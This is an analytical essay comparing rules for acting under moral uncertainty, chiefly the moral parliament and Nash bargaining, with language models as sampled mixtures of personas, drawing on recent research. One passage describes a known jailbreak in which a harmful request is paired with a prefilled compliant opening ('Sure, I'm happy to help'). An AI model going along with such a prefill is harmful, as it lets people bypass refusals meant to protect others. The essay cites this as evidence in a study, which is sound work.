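# Persona mixtures and the moral parliament: does drawing a character amount to moral compromise?

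## Moral uncertainty and the characters of a language model

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires rather than about the facts. Someone may know exactly what a donation would achieve and still not know whether she has a duty to make it. Philosophers have developed several rules for acting under moral uncertainty. In one, the moral parliament, the undecided person imagines an assembly of delegates who hold rival moral views. A large language model can look like such an assembly because it may reason in different moral styles when the same person asks the same question twice.

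Suppose a doctor asks a model, in ten separate conversations, whether she may break a patient's confidence to protect a third person from harm. Six answers reason from consequences and say she may, because the harm is serious and the breach is small. Four reason from duty and say she may not, because she promised, and a promise still holds when it becomes inconvenient. A doctor who asks only once gets one answer, which may give no weight to the other outlook. To her, the process looks more like a slightly biased coin toss than a compromise, although the ten answers together might pass for a compromise in which each outlook gets roughly its share.

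Real models do split like this, at least in their verdicts. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked OpenAI's o3-mini 100 times whether it is morally permissible to push a person off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will otherwise kill five people. The model answered yes 53 times and no 47 times. When the prompt fully described the scene and asked "Should I push the person off the bridge?", the split was 71 to 29. Many questions produce no split. On the ordinary trolley problem, where pulling a lever sends the trolley towards one person instead of five, o3-mini favoured pulling the lever every time, however Himmelreich worded the question. He allowed only yes or no answers, so we cannot tell from his counts whether the model based one verdict on consequences and the other on duty.

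### Credence, choiceworthiness and stakes

A moral theory here is a view that ranks options as better or worse, or sorts them into permissible and impermissible. Utilitarianism ranks them by the total welfare they produce. According to deontological theories, some acts, such as lying or killing, break a duty even when they lead to better results. An agent's credence in a theory is how likely she thinks it is to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1.

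*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses the word "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing an option. Some theories allow choiceworthiness to be measured numerically, so that one option can be slightly better than a second and far better than a third. Others only rank the options. The stakes of a choice, on a given theory, are roughly the gap in choiceworthiness between the options. For example, the choice between beef and beans has low stakes on a theory where animals count for nothing, but enormous stakes on one where they count as much as people.

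Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty poses a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes externalism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. Elizabeth Harman, who defends externalism, argues that if what a person ought to do depended on her moral beliefs, ignorance of basic morality would excuse wrongdoing, and that it does not. The usual reply is that people have to act even though they can't simply look up the true principles. The rules below presuppose that this reply is correct.

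### Three rules for the undecided

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives an example in which the three main rules lead to different choices. Kira is ordering dinner and divides her credence among four moral theories. On the first, only human welfare matters. On the second, the welfare of pigs matters too, but that of clams is negligible. On the third, all animals matter, and on the fourth, eating pork is always forbidden. She would enjoy the pork pie most and the curry least.

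| Theory | Kira's credence | Dishes she may order |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans matter | 40% | pork pie |
| Pigs matter too, clams do not | 30% | linguine with clams |
| All animals matter | 10% | lentil curry |
| Pork is forbidden | 20% | the linguine or the curry |

**My Favourite Theory** is the rule of following the theory in which one has the most credence. Under this rule, Kira orders the pie, although she is 60% sure this is wrong. The rule's main weakness is that what it recommends depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If her credence in utilitarianism is split equally among ten variants, each gets 9%, so egoism becomes her favourite theory and she must act on it.

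**My Favourite Option** means choosing the option most likely to be permissible. Here that is the linguine, which has a 50% chance (30% plus 20%). Splitting a theory into variants no longer matters, but the rule ignores how much is at stake. Someone following it would take a 49% chance of committing an atrocity over a 51% chance of doing something slightly wrong.

Neither rule allows hedging, which means choosing an option because it does acceptably well on several theories, even if it is best on none. MacAskill and his co-authors give the example of Susan, who is evenly divided on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. The third is slightly wrong on both. Most people would want her to take the third, but both rules forbid it. Gustafsson, who had earlier defended the first rule, adds in *Second Thoughts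 About My Favourite Theory* that each rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite series, according to every theory in which the agent has any credence.

**Maximizing expected choiceworthiness**, or MEC, borrows the standard method for uncertainty about facts. A doctor has three drugs. The first is sure to give a partial cure, worth 90. Of the other two, one cures completely (100) and the other kills (−100), and she cannot tell which is which. Each of these has an expected value of 0, so she should prescribe the first, even though it is certain not to be the best drug on the shelf. MEC treats moral theories the way this calculation treats the unknown facts. For an option *a*,

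EC(*a*) = Σ credence(*T*) × choiceworthiness of *a* on *T*,

where the sum runs over every theory *T* in which the agent has credence. She picks the option with the highest total.

MacAskill and colleagues argue for extending the method from factual to moral uncertainty. In their example, Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and she does not know whether her doubt is factual (what can chickens experience?) or moral (which experiences make something a person?). It would be very odd if she had to settle which it is before deciding what to eat.

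Kira's case comes without numbers, so the scores here are invented. On the human-welfare theory, the pie, the linguine and the curry score 3, 2 and 1. The two animal theories give the same scores, except that a meal made from an animal they care about scores −100. The no-pork theory gives the pie −100 and the other dishes 0. The pie then has an expected choiceworthiness of −58.8, the linguine −8.6 and the curry 0.8, so Kira orders the curry, which neither of the other rules would have chosen. But if the score for the clams were −5 instead of −100, the linguine would win, 0.9 to 0.8. The choice depends on the sizes of the scores, and MEC's two main difficulties both arise from this dependence.

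### Fanaticism and the problem of comparing theories

The first difficulty is fanaticism, where a theory with very low credence can determine the decision if the stakes on it are high enough. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time for only one of two rooms. A collapsed person is visible in the right-hand room. The left-hand room has four residents, with an even chance that they are at home, so going left saves two people in expectation. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which scores left at −1 and right at −2. It has 1% credence in a deontological theory with an absolute duty to rescue the person in plain danger, which scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000.

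EC(left) = 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99

EC(right) = 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98

The robot goes right, on the strength of a theory it is 99% sure is false.

Infinite stakes make matters worse. If a theory treats lying as infinitely wrong, then any credence in it rules out a lie that would save ten lives. And since an agent should also have a little credence in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, the calculation no longer gives any guidance. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this would break MEC. Their main defence is that tiny chances of infinite outcomes cause the same trouble for decisions under uncertainty about ordinary facts, so a solution there should also work for moral uncertainty. Szabo and colleagues would rather change the rule, for instance by ranking options by their credence-weighted median instead of their mean. This prevents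 the robot's 1% theory from dictating the choice, but it also means that any theory with more than half the credence decides the ranking alone, however high the stakes are on other theories.

The second difficulty is that nobody agrees how to put two theories on one scale, or whether it is possible. A theory's ranking of options, even when it includes risky ones, fixes its scores only up to a choice of unit and zero point. Multiplying all of its scores by the same positive number doesn't change what the theory recommends, but it can change what MEC recommends. If the robot's deontological scores are divided by 1,000, to −10 and −1, the totals become −1.09 for left and −1.99 for right, and the robot now goes left. Szabo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all scores sit on a common scale. If the scores do not share a scale, the robot's fanaticism came partly from the choice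 of units.

Some replies are promising. Two versions of utilitarianism that differ only on whether animals count presumably assign the same value to a human life, which gives them a shared unit. For theories with less in common, some philosophers propose rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance across all possible options, so that every theory has equal influence before being weighted by credence. This requires a measure of the set of all possible options, and it is not obvious that a non-arbitrary one exists. Sceptics think the search for a common scale is hopeless. *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté 2023) argues that, on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, the quantity people are supposed to maximize under MEC is undefined.

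### Sampling an answer, and the idea of a persona

A language model can answer the doctor in two different ways because its answers are sampled, one word at a time. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, which may be a piece of a word). A program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Near 0, the program almost always picks the most likely word. At 1, the default in Himmelreich's tests, it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Two runs can draw different words early on, and the later words depend on those. Once an answer has begun "No, because you promised", an argument from duty is very likely to come next.

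The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. So for each question, a model has a probability distribution over complete answers, and each answer the doctor sees is one draw from it. Her ten draws are weak evidence of the odds, since a fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses about 38% of the time. The odds can also change. Himmelreich found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, endorsed pulling the lever in 30% of its answers on one day and 14% nine days later, with the same model version and prompt. Most of the other answers were refusals or evasions, and he suspects that the safety filtering around the model changed.

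A persona is a character, with values and habits, that a language model can simulate, such as a stern believer in promises or a cheerful calculator of costs and benefits. On an account known as the persona selection model, training gives a model many such characters and then favours some over others. A persona mixture is a model that answers as if it first selected a persona at random (the draw) and then let that persona answer. A persona's weight is the probability that the draw selects it in a given context. This definition concerns the pattern of the answers and leaves open what happens inside the model.

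A persona is also looser than a moral theory. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) held three small models to a single school of ethics and asked them differently framed questions about the same moral scenario. They then translated the answers into formal logic and checked for contradictions. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. Larger models may well do better, but a model that talks like a utilitarian need not be applying any one utilitarian theory, so it would be a mistake to treat persona weights as credences in theories.

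The moral parliament was designed for someone in Kira's position. In the version Bostrom first published in *Moral uncertainty towards a solution* (2009), each theory gets delegates in proportion to her credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. Newberry and Ord later developed the idea as a way to reach genuine compromise without a common scale of choiceworthiness. A persona mixture also has several moral outlooks, a number for each, and a procedure that produces one answer. When a character is drawn from the mixture, do the outlooks that weren't drawn get anything like what they would have gained by bargaining in a parliament?

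## How the moral parliament reaches a decision

Bostrom described the parliament in 2009 as a kind of metaphor, one that he and his colleague Toby Ord did not think was exactly right. His example was a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that people should produce the greatest possible sum of happiness. Her parliament mostly votes for whatever suits her. But the utilitarian delegates care much more about some issues than others, so they trade their influence on minor issues for support on major ones. She might give part of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live completely selfishly.

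With 90 of the 100 seats, the egoists can win every vote, so it isn't obvious why they would trade. Bostrom's answer was to have the delegates believe, falsely, that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. An option with 10% of the votes would then have a 10% chance, which makes even a small party worth bargaining with. In fact, the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, so the person never has to act on the result of a lottery.

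*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to formalize the idea, reproduces a comment in which Bostrom wrote that delegates should not blackmail one another. He had no full account of what that rules out, and no rule for setting the agenda.

### From seats to ballot

Newberry and Ord made the sketch more like a procedure. In the simplest case, each percentage point of credence in a theory gives it one seat in a parliament of 100. A bigger parliament can accommodate credences that aren't whole percentages. Because delegates vote as individuals, it makes no difference whether 90 utilitarians sit as one party or as ten parties of nine, provided they agree about the choice at hand. This removes the counting problem that undermined My Favourite Theory.

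The agent then sets a motion, which is a question with a list of options. Newberry and Ord leave this mostly to common sense. A choice should go to the parliament if it has some moral weight and its options are reasonably clear. (How many choices to bundle into one sitting is a harder matter, and it becomes pressing once decisions repeat.)

Next the delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, or agree on a compromise. They can also propose a new option. If a delegate in Kira's parliament suggested a mushroom pie nearly as good as the pork one, that might end the argument over her dinner.

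Finally, each delegate votes for one option. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option's probability of winning equals its share of the votes. A party with 51 of 100 seats can ignore everyone else under majority rule, but under proportional chances voting even a party with 90 seats faces a 10% chance of getting an option it strongly opposes, so it has a reason to offer the other ten delegates a compromise.

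*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) illustrates this incentive with an example. Each theory gets a lottery ticket instead of a bloc of votes, but the reasoning is the same. Ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer can block the first shaft and save the giraffes, block the second and save the canaries, or block neither, in which case some of each survive. She divides her credence evenly between a view on which all the animals have equal moral status and a view on which saving a canary is worth a quarter as much as saving a giraffe.

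| | Equal status | Canaries count for a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Even lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

Without a deal, one side would vote for the canaries and the other for the giraffes, and each would expect the value in the bottom row. Blocking neither shaft is better for both sides, so they agree to vote for it. Each side compares figures only within its own column, so they don't need a common scale.

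### The lottery that never takes place

A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that almost no delegate supported. Newberry and Ord therefore keep Bostrom's trick, in which the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, and the agent then carries out the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice that no lottery takes place, but the agent can stipulate that her imaginary delegates don't notice.

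The trick changes nothing when all the delegates agree on a compromise, because the compromise has all the votes, but it matters when they can't agree. Kaczmarek and his co-authors describe someone who could push a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers. He has 10% credence in a theory that tells him to push and 90% in one that forbids it. The delegates have no middle option to agree on, and a real lottery would leave a 10% chance that he kills the man. The three authors disagree about whether this is acceptable. One finds it plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer a second version of their theory, in which he does whatever the lottery was most likely to select, because they say a theory of this kind is supposed to recommend a definite action.

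However, the pretence can lead the agent to choose an option that most delegates abhor. Delegates who trust the lottery have no reason to unite against such an option, because if it has 40% of the votes, it has a 40% chance of winning however the other 60% are divided. But the agent actually picks the option with the most votes, so the option can win if its opponents split their votes.

### Kira's dinner in parliament

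Kira's case shows how this could happen. Her credences give 40 seats to the humans-only theory, 30 to the theory that also counts pigs but not clams, 10 to the one that counts all animals and 20 to the ban on pork. My Favourite Theory chose the pie for her, My Favourite Option the linguine and MEC the curry. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose the curry too. Sixty delegates, all but those of the humans-only theory, strongly oppose the pie. Only the ten all-animals delegates object as strongly to the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

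They offer this as a reasonable guess, since the example has too little structure for a proof. The deal is harder to reach than it looks, because curry is the dish Kira would enjoy least and is therefore the worst of the three on the humans-only theory. That theory's 40 delegates would lose by agreeing to serve curry for certain, since any lottery that includes another dish gives them some chance of something better. The other delegates could offer nothing within this one dinner to make up for that loss.

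Suppose the talks fail. The pie has 40 votes, the linguine 30 and the curry 10. The remaining 20 votes belong to the delegates who forbid pork, and they don't mind which of the other two dishes wins. If more than half of them vote for the curry, the pie comes first with 40 votes, even though 60 delegates think it seriously wrong.

To reach the curry, the delegates need a better menu or something to trade from outside the dinner. Newberry and Ord allow vote trading across motions. The humans-only delegates have only a little of Kira's pleasure at stake, so they might give up their dinner votes for a small concession, such as support on a motion about how much she donates to a children's hospital. But the delegates who care about pigs and not clams could use the same kind of trade to get the linguine. Whether the parliament reaches a compromise therefore depends a good deal on what other motions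 are on its agenda.

### Why it is not random dictatorship

Random dictatorship is a lottery that picks one voter and carries out that voter's favourite option. Proportional chances voting can work in nearly the same way, by drawing one ballot from a hat containing them all. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the mathematical similarity in a footnote but reject the name, because delegates in their parliament bargain before they vote. The drawn ballot may name a compromise that the delegate who cast it accepted after considering what the other delegates wanted and how many votes they had.

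In the mineshaft case, every delegate would vote to block neither shaft, so it would not matter which ballot was drawn. A random dictator would never choose that option, because no delegate ranks it first. The two procedures can therefore lead to different actions even when they allocate seats and draw at random in the same way.

The same distinction applies to a persona mixture. If a persona, once drawn, gives the answer it would have given on its own, the draw is a random dictatorship, however closely the persona weights match anyone's credences. To resemble the parliament, the personas' answers would have to reflect some accommodation between them. Newberry and Ord's final version also uses no lottery, so the same delegates facing the same motion always reach the same verdict, except in ties, whereas the doctor who asked her question ten times got two different verdicts.

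### Bargaining without a vote

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the parliamentary idea "extremely underspecified". They drop the voting and keep the bargaining, using a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for parties who would all gain from an agreement but disagree about which one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, an earlier version of the paper, set out the model as follows. The agent chooses the option *a* that maximizes

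(*u*₁(*a*) − *d*₁)^*p*₁ × (*u*₂(*a*) − *d*₂)^*p*₂ × … × (*u*ₙ(*a*) − *d*ₙ)^*p*ₙ.

Here *u*ᵢ(*a*) is the choiceworthiness of *a* on theory *i*, *p*ᵢ is the agent's credence in that theory, and *d*ᵢ is the theory's score for the fallback, which is the outcome if the parties fail to agree. Each bracket therefore measures how much better *a* is than the fallback on theory *i*. An option, which may be a lottery, is eligible only if it is at least as good as the fallback on every theory.

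Choosing the option with the largest product avoids two earlier problems. If one theory's scores all become a thousand times larger, every option's product grows in the same proportion, so the winner stays the same. The theories therefore need no common scale, although each must have numerical scores of its own. And if the agent splits a theory into two identical copies, their exponents add up to the original exponent, so the result stays the same.

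MEC adds up credence-weighted scores, whereas maximizing the Nash product is equivalent to maximizing the sum of credence-weighted logarithms of the gains. Because a logarithm falls steeply as a gain approaches zero, an option that gives some theory almost no gain does badly. Suppose an agent divides her credence evenly between two theories, with a fallback of zero on both. One option has an expected score of 1.5 on each theory, and another scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second. If the scores share a scale, MEC ranks the options equally, since both average 1.5. The first option has the higher Nash product, 1.5 compared with √2, or about 1.41.

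This caution does not always change the result. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two theories score three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), again with a fallback of zero. The Nash solution is the middle option whenever the agent's credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. MEC gives the same answer over the same range if those scores are taken as a common scale. Outside that range, the two rules can differ. At 80% credence in the first theory, MEC gives that theory's favourite, while the Nash solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of the favourite and a two-thirds chance of the middle option.

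Newberry and Ord claim a larger advantage for parliaments over MEC, which they say struggles to find compromises at all. Suppose two extreme options score (10, 1) and (1, 10), and a compromise scores (5, 5). MEC can never choose the compromise, whatever the credences or the exchange rate between the theories, but delegates who expect a lottery between the extremes wouldn't choose it either. Whatever the odds, their two expected scores add up to 11, so at least one side expects 5.5 or more and would reject the compromise. Some other kind of parliament might select such an option, but under the ballot Newberry and Ord prefer, delegates have no reason to choose it unless they dislike risk.

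### Where the fallback comes from

If negotiations over a house fail, the fallback is that no sale takes place. Bargaining between moral theories has no such built-in fallback, so somebody has to choose one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. One gives each theory the worst score it could receive from any available option. Another is random dictatorship, which selects a theory at random, with probability equal to the agent's credence in it, and takes the option that theory ranks highest. A third is whatever would happen if the agent did nothing.

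The choice of fallback can settle the outcome. In an example with two options and two theories, the first theory has 99% credence and scores the options at 1 and 0, while the second has 1% credence and scores them at 0 and 1. If the fallback scores −1,000 on the first theory and −0.01 on the second, the Nash solution selects the second option with certainty. The first theory's preferred option loses, despite that theory's much higher credence, because a breakdown in bargaining would be so much worse by its standards. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that their approach resists fanaticism somewhat better than MEC does, but is not immune to it.

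In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves points out that the method also gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. Such a theory gains nothing from any agreement, so its factor in the product is always zero, which makes the whole product zero.

### When the bargain is itself a lottery

The Nash version does more than allow randomizing. It sometimes recommends a lottery over every definite option. The simplest case has two options and two theories that rank them in opposite orders, with each theory's worst score as the fallback. If the agent takes the first option with probability *q*, the first theory's gain is proportional to *q* and the second's to 1 − *q*. So she maximizes

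*q*^*p*₁ × (1 − *q*)^*p*₂,

which is largest when *q* = *p*₁. The best bargain is to follow each theory with a probability equal to one's credence in it, and that is exactly random dictatorship.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the result to Jenny, who can either kill one person or let two die and who divides her credence evenly between two theories, one favouring each option. She should flip a fair coin. The advice changes if she settles this together with another decision, because a bargain can then trade one decision off against the other. Greaves gives the example of a person with 90% credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% that it is seriously wrong. MEC would probably recommend that this person refrain, whereas the Nash approach recommends eating meat with 90% probability.

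Many people will find that hard to accept, because it ignores how much is at stake. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack* raised the same worry about parliaments in general. If an option is slightly better under the more probable theory but disastrous under its rival, it still wins a single vote between two options, even when the first theory is only slightly more probable. Other contributors proposed having the delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy bills so that the delegates who expect a disaster have something to trade.

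When there are only two options, drawing a persona with probabilities that match one's credences gives the same lottery as this bargain would. The persona mixture differs from a negotiated outcome only when there is a third option that could serve as a compromise between the theories, or another decision to trade against.

For Kira's three options, using the scores invented earlier and each theory's worst score as its fallback, the Nash solution is a lottery with about an 80% chance of linguine, a 20% chance of curry and no chance of the pie. The solution can't be curry for certain, because that would give the humans-only theory no gain over its fallback. (Random dictatorship would need a further rule to serve as the fallback here, because two dishes tie for best under the ban on pork.) The bargain rules out the pie, which a plain draw would not, but it still ends in a lottery.

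Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate their unease about this feature of their model with James, who has a fixed sum to give away and cannot decide, on moral grounds, between fighting poverty and helping animals. Many people in his position want to split the money. If each theory's score rises linearly with the amount its cause receives, James may split the money in proportion to his credences under the Nash approach, but he may equally well toss a weighted coin and give everything to the winning cause. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin, and they count this result against the Nash approach. In 2019 they tentatively judged it inferior to at least one version of MEC. By 2024 they considered the comparison an open question, though Kaczmarek and colleagues report that the published paper still raises the worry about randomizing.

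Kaczmarek and his co-authors split the money itself by changing what happens when there is no deal. In their model, each theory owns a share proportional to the agent's credence in it and spends that share as it likes, unless a deal would leave every party better off. James would then give to both causes instead of tossing a coin to choose between them.

### No agreed design

Newberry and Ord also object to their own proposal on the grounds that specifying the parliament completely might require solving the problem of ideal government first. MEC is based on a widely accepted theory of how to act when uncertain about facts, but the parliament is modeled on politics, where no comparable agreement exists. Real parliaments differ in almost every respect, and a family of impossibility theorems shows that every voting method has at least one serious theoretical defect. In the moral parliament,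 for example, verdicts across several choices can form a cycle.

They reply that this is a challenge, not a refutation. Plato pictured the state as the soul on a larger scale, and they add that he would not be surprised if justice were about equally hard to achieve in both.

The reply is fair, but the missing details matter. Kira's credences and menu led to curry on Newberry and Ord's informal reading, to a lottery between linguine and curry on the Nash formula, and possibly to the pie if talks collapse and the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord also show that the older rules can count as parliaments of a sort. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is one in which delegates approve as many options as they like but may not make deals. MEC is one in which they score every option, again without deals, and the highest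 total wins. By such a broad definition, random dictatorship is also a parliament, in which delegates may not negotiate and one drawn at random decides. We therefore learn very little from calling a persona mixture a moral parliament until we know which rules its members follow, and above all whether they bargain.

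## How a model comes to answer as one character, and what sets the odds

The software writes each answer one word at a time, with no separate step that picks a character. Yet some of the doctor's ten answers are in the voice of duty from start to finish, and others are in the voice of consequences. Each voice appears with a certain frequency, and whether persona weights can serve as seats in a parliament depends on what sets that frequency.

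The fullest account is *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. During pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Much of that text is by or about people, so predicting it well requires some grasp of how different people think. In one of the essay's examples, Linda asks a former colleague for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. Pre-training therefore leaves the model with a distribution over personas, including real people, fictional characters and science-fiction robots.

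The second phase, post-training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on conversations between a user and a character called the Assistant, adjusting it until the Assistant's replies are the kind they want. Marks and colleagues treat each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, which shifts weight toward characters who would have given the rewarded reply. The result is still a distribution over characters, though a narrower one, so chance and the contents of the conversation still affect which version of the Assistant a user meets.

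### Authors, objects and characters

Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several predecessors. One of them, Andreas (2022), tested it on a toy encyclopedia in *Language Models as Agent Models*. A third of the encyclopedia's imaginary authors believe one set of statements, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements by a single author, and trained a small neural network to predict them without information about who wrote each one.

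The network then wrote its own articles. Of these, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and 36% could only have come from an author who believed everything. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, so the network had also learned to track authorship. Each article was about as consistent as its supposed author, but the collection as a whole contradicted itself. Andreas concluded that it makes no sense to ask what such a network believes, because only the authors it imitates have beliefs.

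Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use a guessing game to explain why a model need not choose its character at the start. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person would pick an object and stick to it, but the chatbot only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object, so it can't have settled on one at the beginning. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way, at least in models that have had no post-training. A range of characters remains possible, and each reply narrows it.

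The doctor could run the same check by regenerating the model's fourth reply several times, after three exchanges in which it has talked about promises. On this account, the character might vary a little, but only among those who could plausibly have given the first three replies.

### A draw spread over many words

The idea has a simple mathematical form. If *x* is the text so far and *y* a possible answer, a persona mixture gives that answer with probability

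*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*k* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*),

where the sum runs over the personas *k*. The first factor is the weight of persona *k* in this context. The second is the probability that persona *k* would give this answer. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use essentially this formula to describe models fresh from pre-training. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, use a version with "latent concepts" instead of personas.

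Suppose that when the doctor asks her question, the consequence-minded character has a weight of 60% and the duty-minded character 40%. Suppose the consequence-minded character would open with "No" 10% of the time and the duty-minded character 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). The chance that the answer opens with "No" is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 42%. Once the program has drawn "No", that word is evidence about who is speaking, and the weight of the duty-minded character rises to 0.36 ÷ 0.42, about 86%. If the next words are "because you promised", and the duty-minded character is ten times as likely as the other to say them at that point, its weight rises above 98%. From there the answer is almost certain to continue in that character's voice.

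This gradual process yields the same odds as drawing a persona first and letting it write the whole answer. Suppose the duty-minded character follows "No" with "because you promised" half the time, and the other does so 5% of the time. Drawing the persona first gives the whole phrase a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 18.3%. Calculating word by word gives 0.42 × (0.857 × 0.5 + 0.143 × 0.05), which is also 18.3%. The two calculations agree for answers of any length, so we can speak of "the draw" without assuming it happens at a particular moment.

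The words a model samples determine which character a particular user gets, but over many conversations they don't change the odds. If the answer opens with "Yes" instead, which happens 58% of the time, the weight of the duty-minded character falls to about 7%. Averaged over both openings, its weight is still 40%, where it began. The user's words can change the odds because they are not sampled from the mixture.

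The temperature setting is a third influence on the odds, and it is independent of both speakers. These figures assume a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the program in effect squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the chance of opening with "Yes" rises from 58% to about 66%. Near 0, the answer opens with "Yes" every time. A developer who lowers the temperature to make a product more predictable moves it away from a lottery and towards My Favourite Theory, in which the largest party always decides.

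Bigelow and colleagues tested how strongly context moves the weights. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that has had post-training, whether it would say various statements. Before each question they inserted up to 128 earlier questions, answered as a chosen persona would have answered them. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a believer in moral nihilism, the sort of character that post-training suppresses. As they added more of these questions and answers, the probability that the model would answer in keeping with the persona barely moved at first, climbed steeply as it approached 50%, and then levelled off. A model of belief updating with four fitted numbers made predictions that had a correlation of 0.98 with the results on held-out data.

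The experimenters wrote those earlier answers, so the result shows directly that a persona can settle in response to a context, but only indirectly that a model's own sampled words have the same effect. A common trick that Marks and colleagues mention is informal evidence for the second point. To get a model to comply with a harmful request, someone writes the opening of its reply, such as "Sure, I'm happy to help", and the model usually continues in the same spirit. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tracks a model's internal state as a persona's statements accumulate in its context. On a scale where 1 means the state matches that persona alone, the average for three personas ended at 0.96.

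*Stories in Space* (2026) points out, however, that earlier work on this kind of updating mostly used lists of statements, which change a model's interpretation fairly steadily, whereas a story can move it back and forth. Long conversations may be more like stories. A character tends to settle, but it can still shift if the user keeps talking. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations caused models to drift away from their usual Assistant character.

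### Four trained ethical characters

Nothing so far shows that a model can hold a character with a recognisable moral outlook rather than just a general tone. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such characters. They started with Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and trained it for helpfulness but not for safety. The resulting model gave harmful answers to 92% of a standard set of dangerous requests.

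They then wrote four constitutions, each a list of ten principles. The first was consequentialist, meaning that only outcomes matter, and the second was deontological. The third came from Aristotle's account of the virtues. The fourth came from his notorious account of the natural slave and was for a "subordinate" agent that takes all its goals from humans. For each constitution, a much larger model criticised and rewrote the helpful model's answers until they complied with the principles. When asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation, the helpful model listed more than 35. The consequentialist and deontological rewrites were both refusals, the first because the plan would do more harm than good and the second because every person has an inviolable dignity.

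Each trained model learned from 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten answers to dangerous requests. Each constitution had three models. The dangerous requests covered many subjects for the broad model, only harassment for one narrow model, and only illegal acts for the other. The test had 360 statements of moral belief, 100 each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics and 60 about deferring to authority. About half were worded so that an adherent would reject them. Another model judged whether each reply agreed with the outlook being tested.

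| Model | Agrees with deontology | Agrees with utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on a constitution | 63% | 61% |
| Consequentialist, broad | 13% | 82% |
| Consequentialist, harassment only | 32% | 84% |
| Consequentialist, illegal acts only | 56% | 75% |
| Deontological, broad | 63% | 16% |
| Deontological, harassment only | 96% | 35% |
| Deontological, illegal acts only | 94% | 60% |

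Training on just a few hundred refusals to help with harassment made a model broadly endorse one school of ethics and turn against its rival. That is hard to explain if the training only brought out a generic good assistant. The results for the other two constitutions were less clear. The original model already agreed with 93% of the virtue statements, so agreement had little room to rise. The broad subordinate model hedged so much that it agreed with only a third of the statements about deference, though it openly disagreed with just 5%.

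I would put less weight on the breadth of the effect than the percentages invite.

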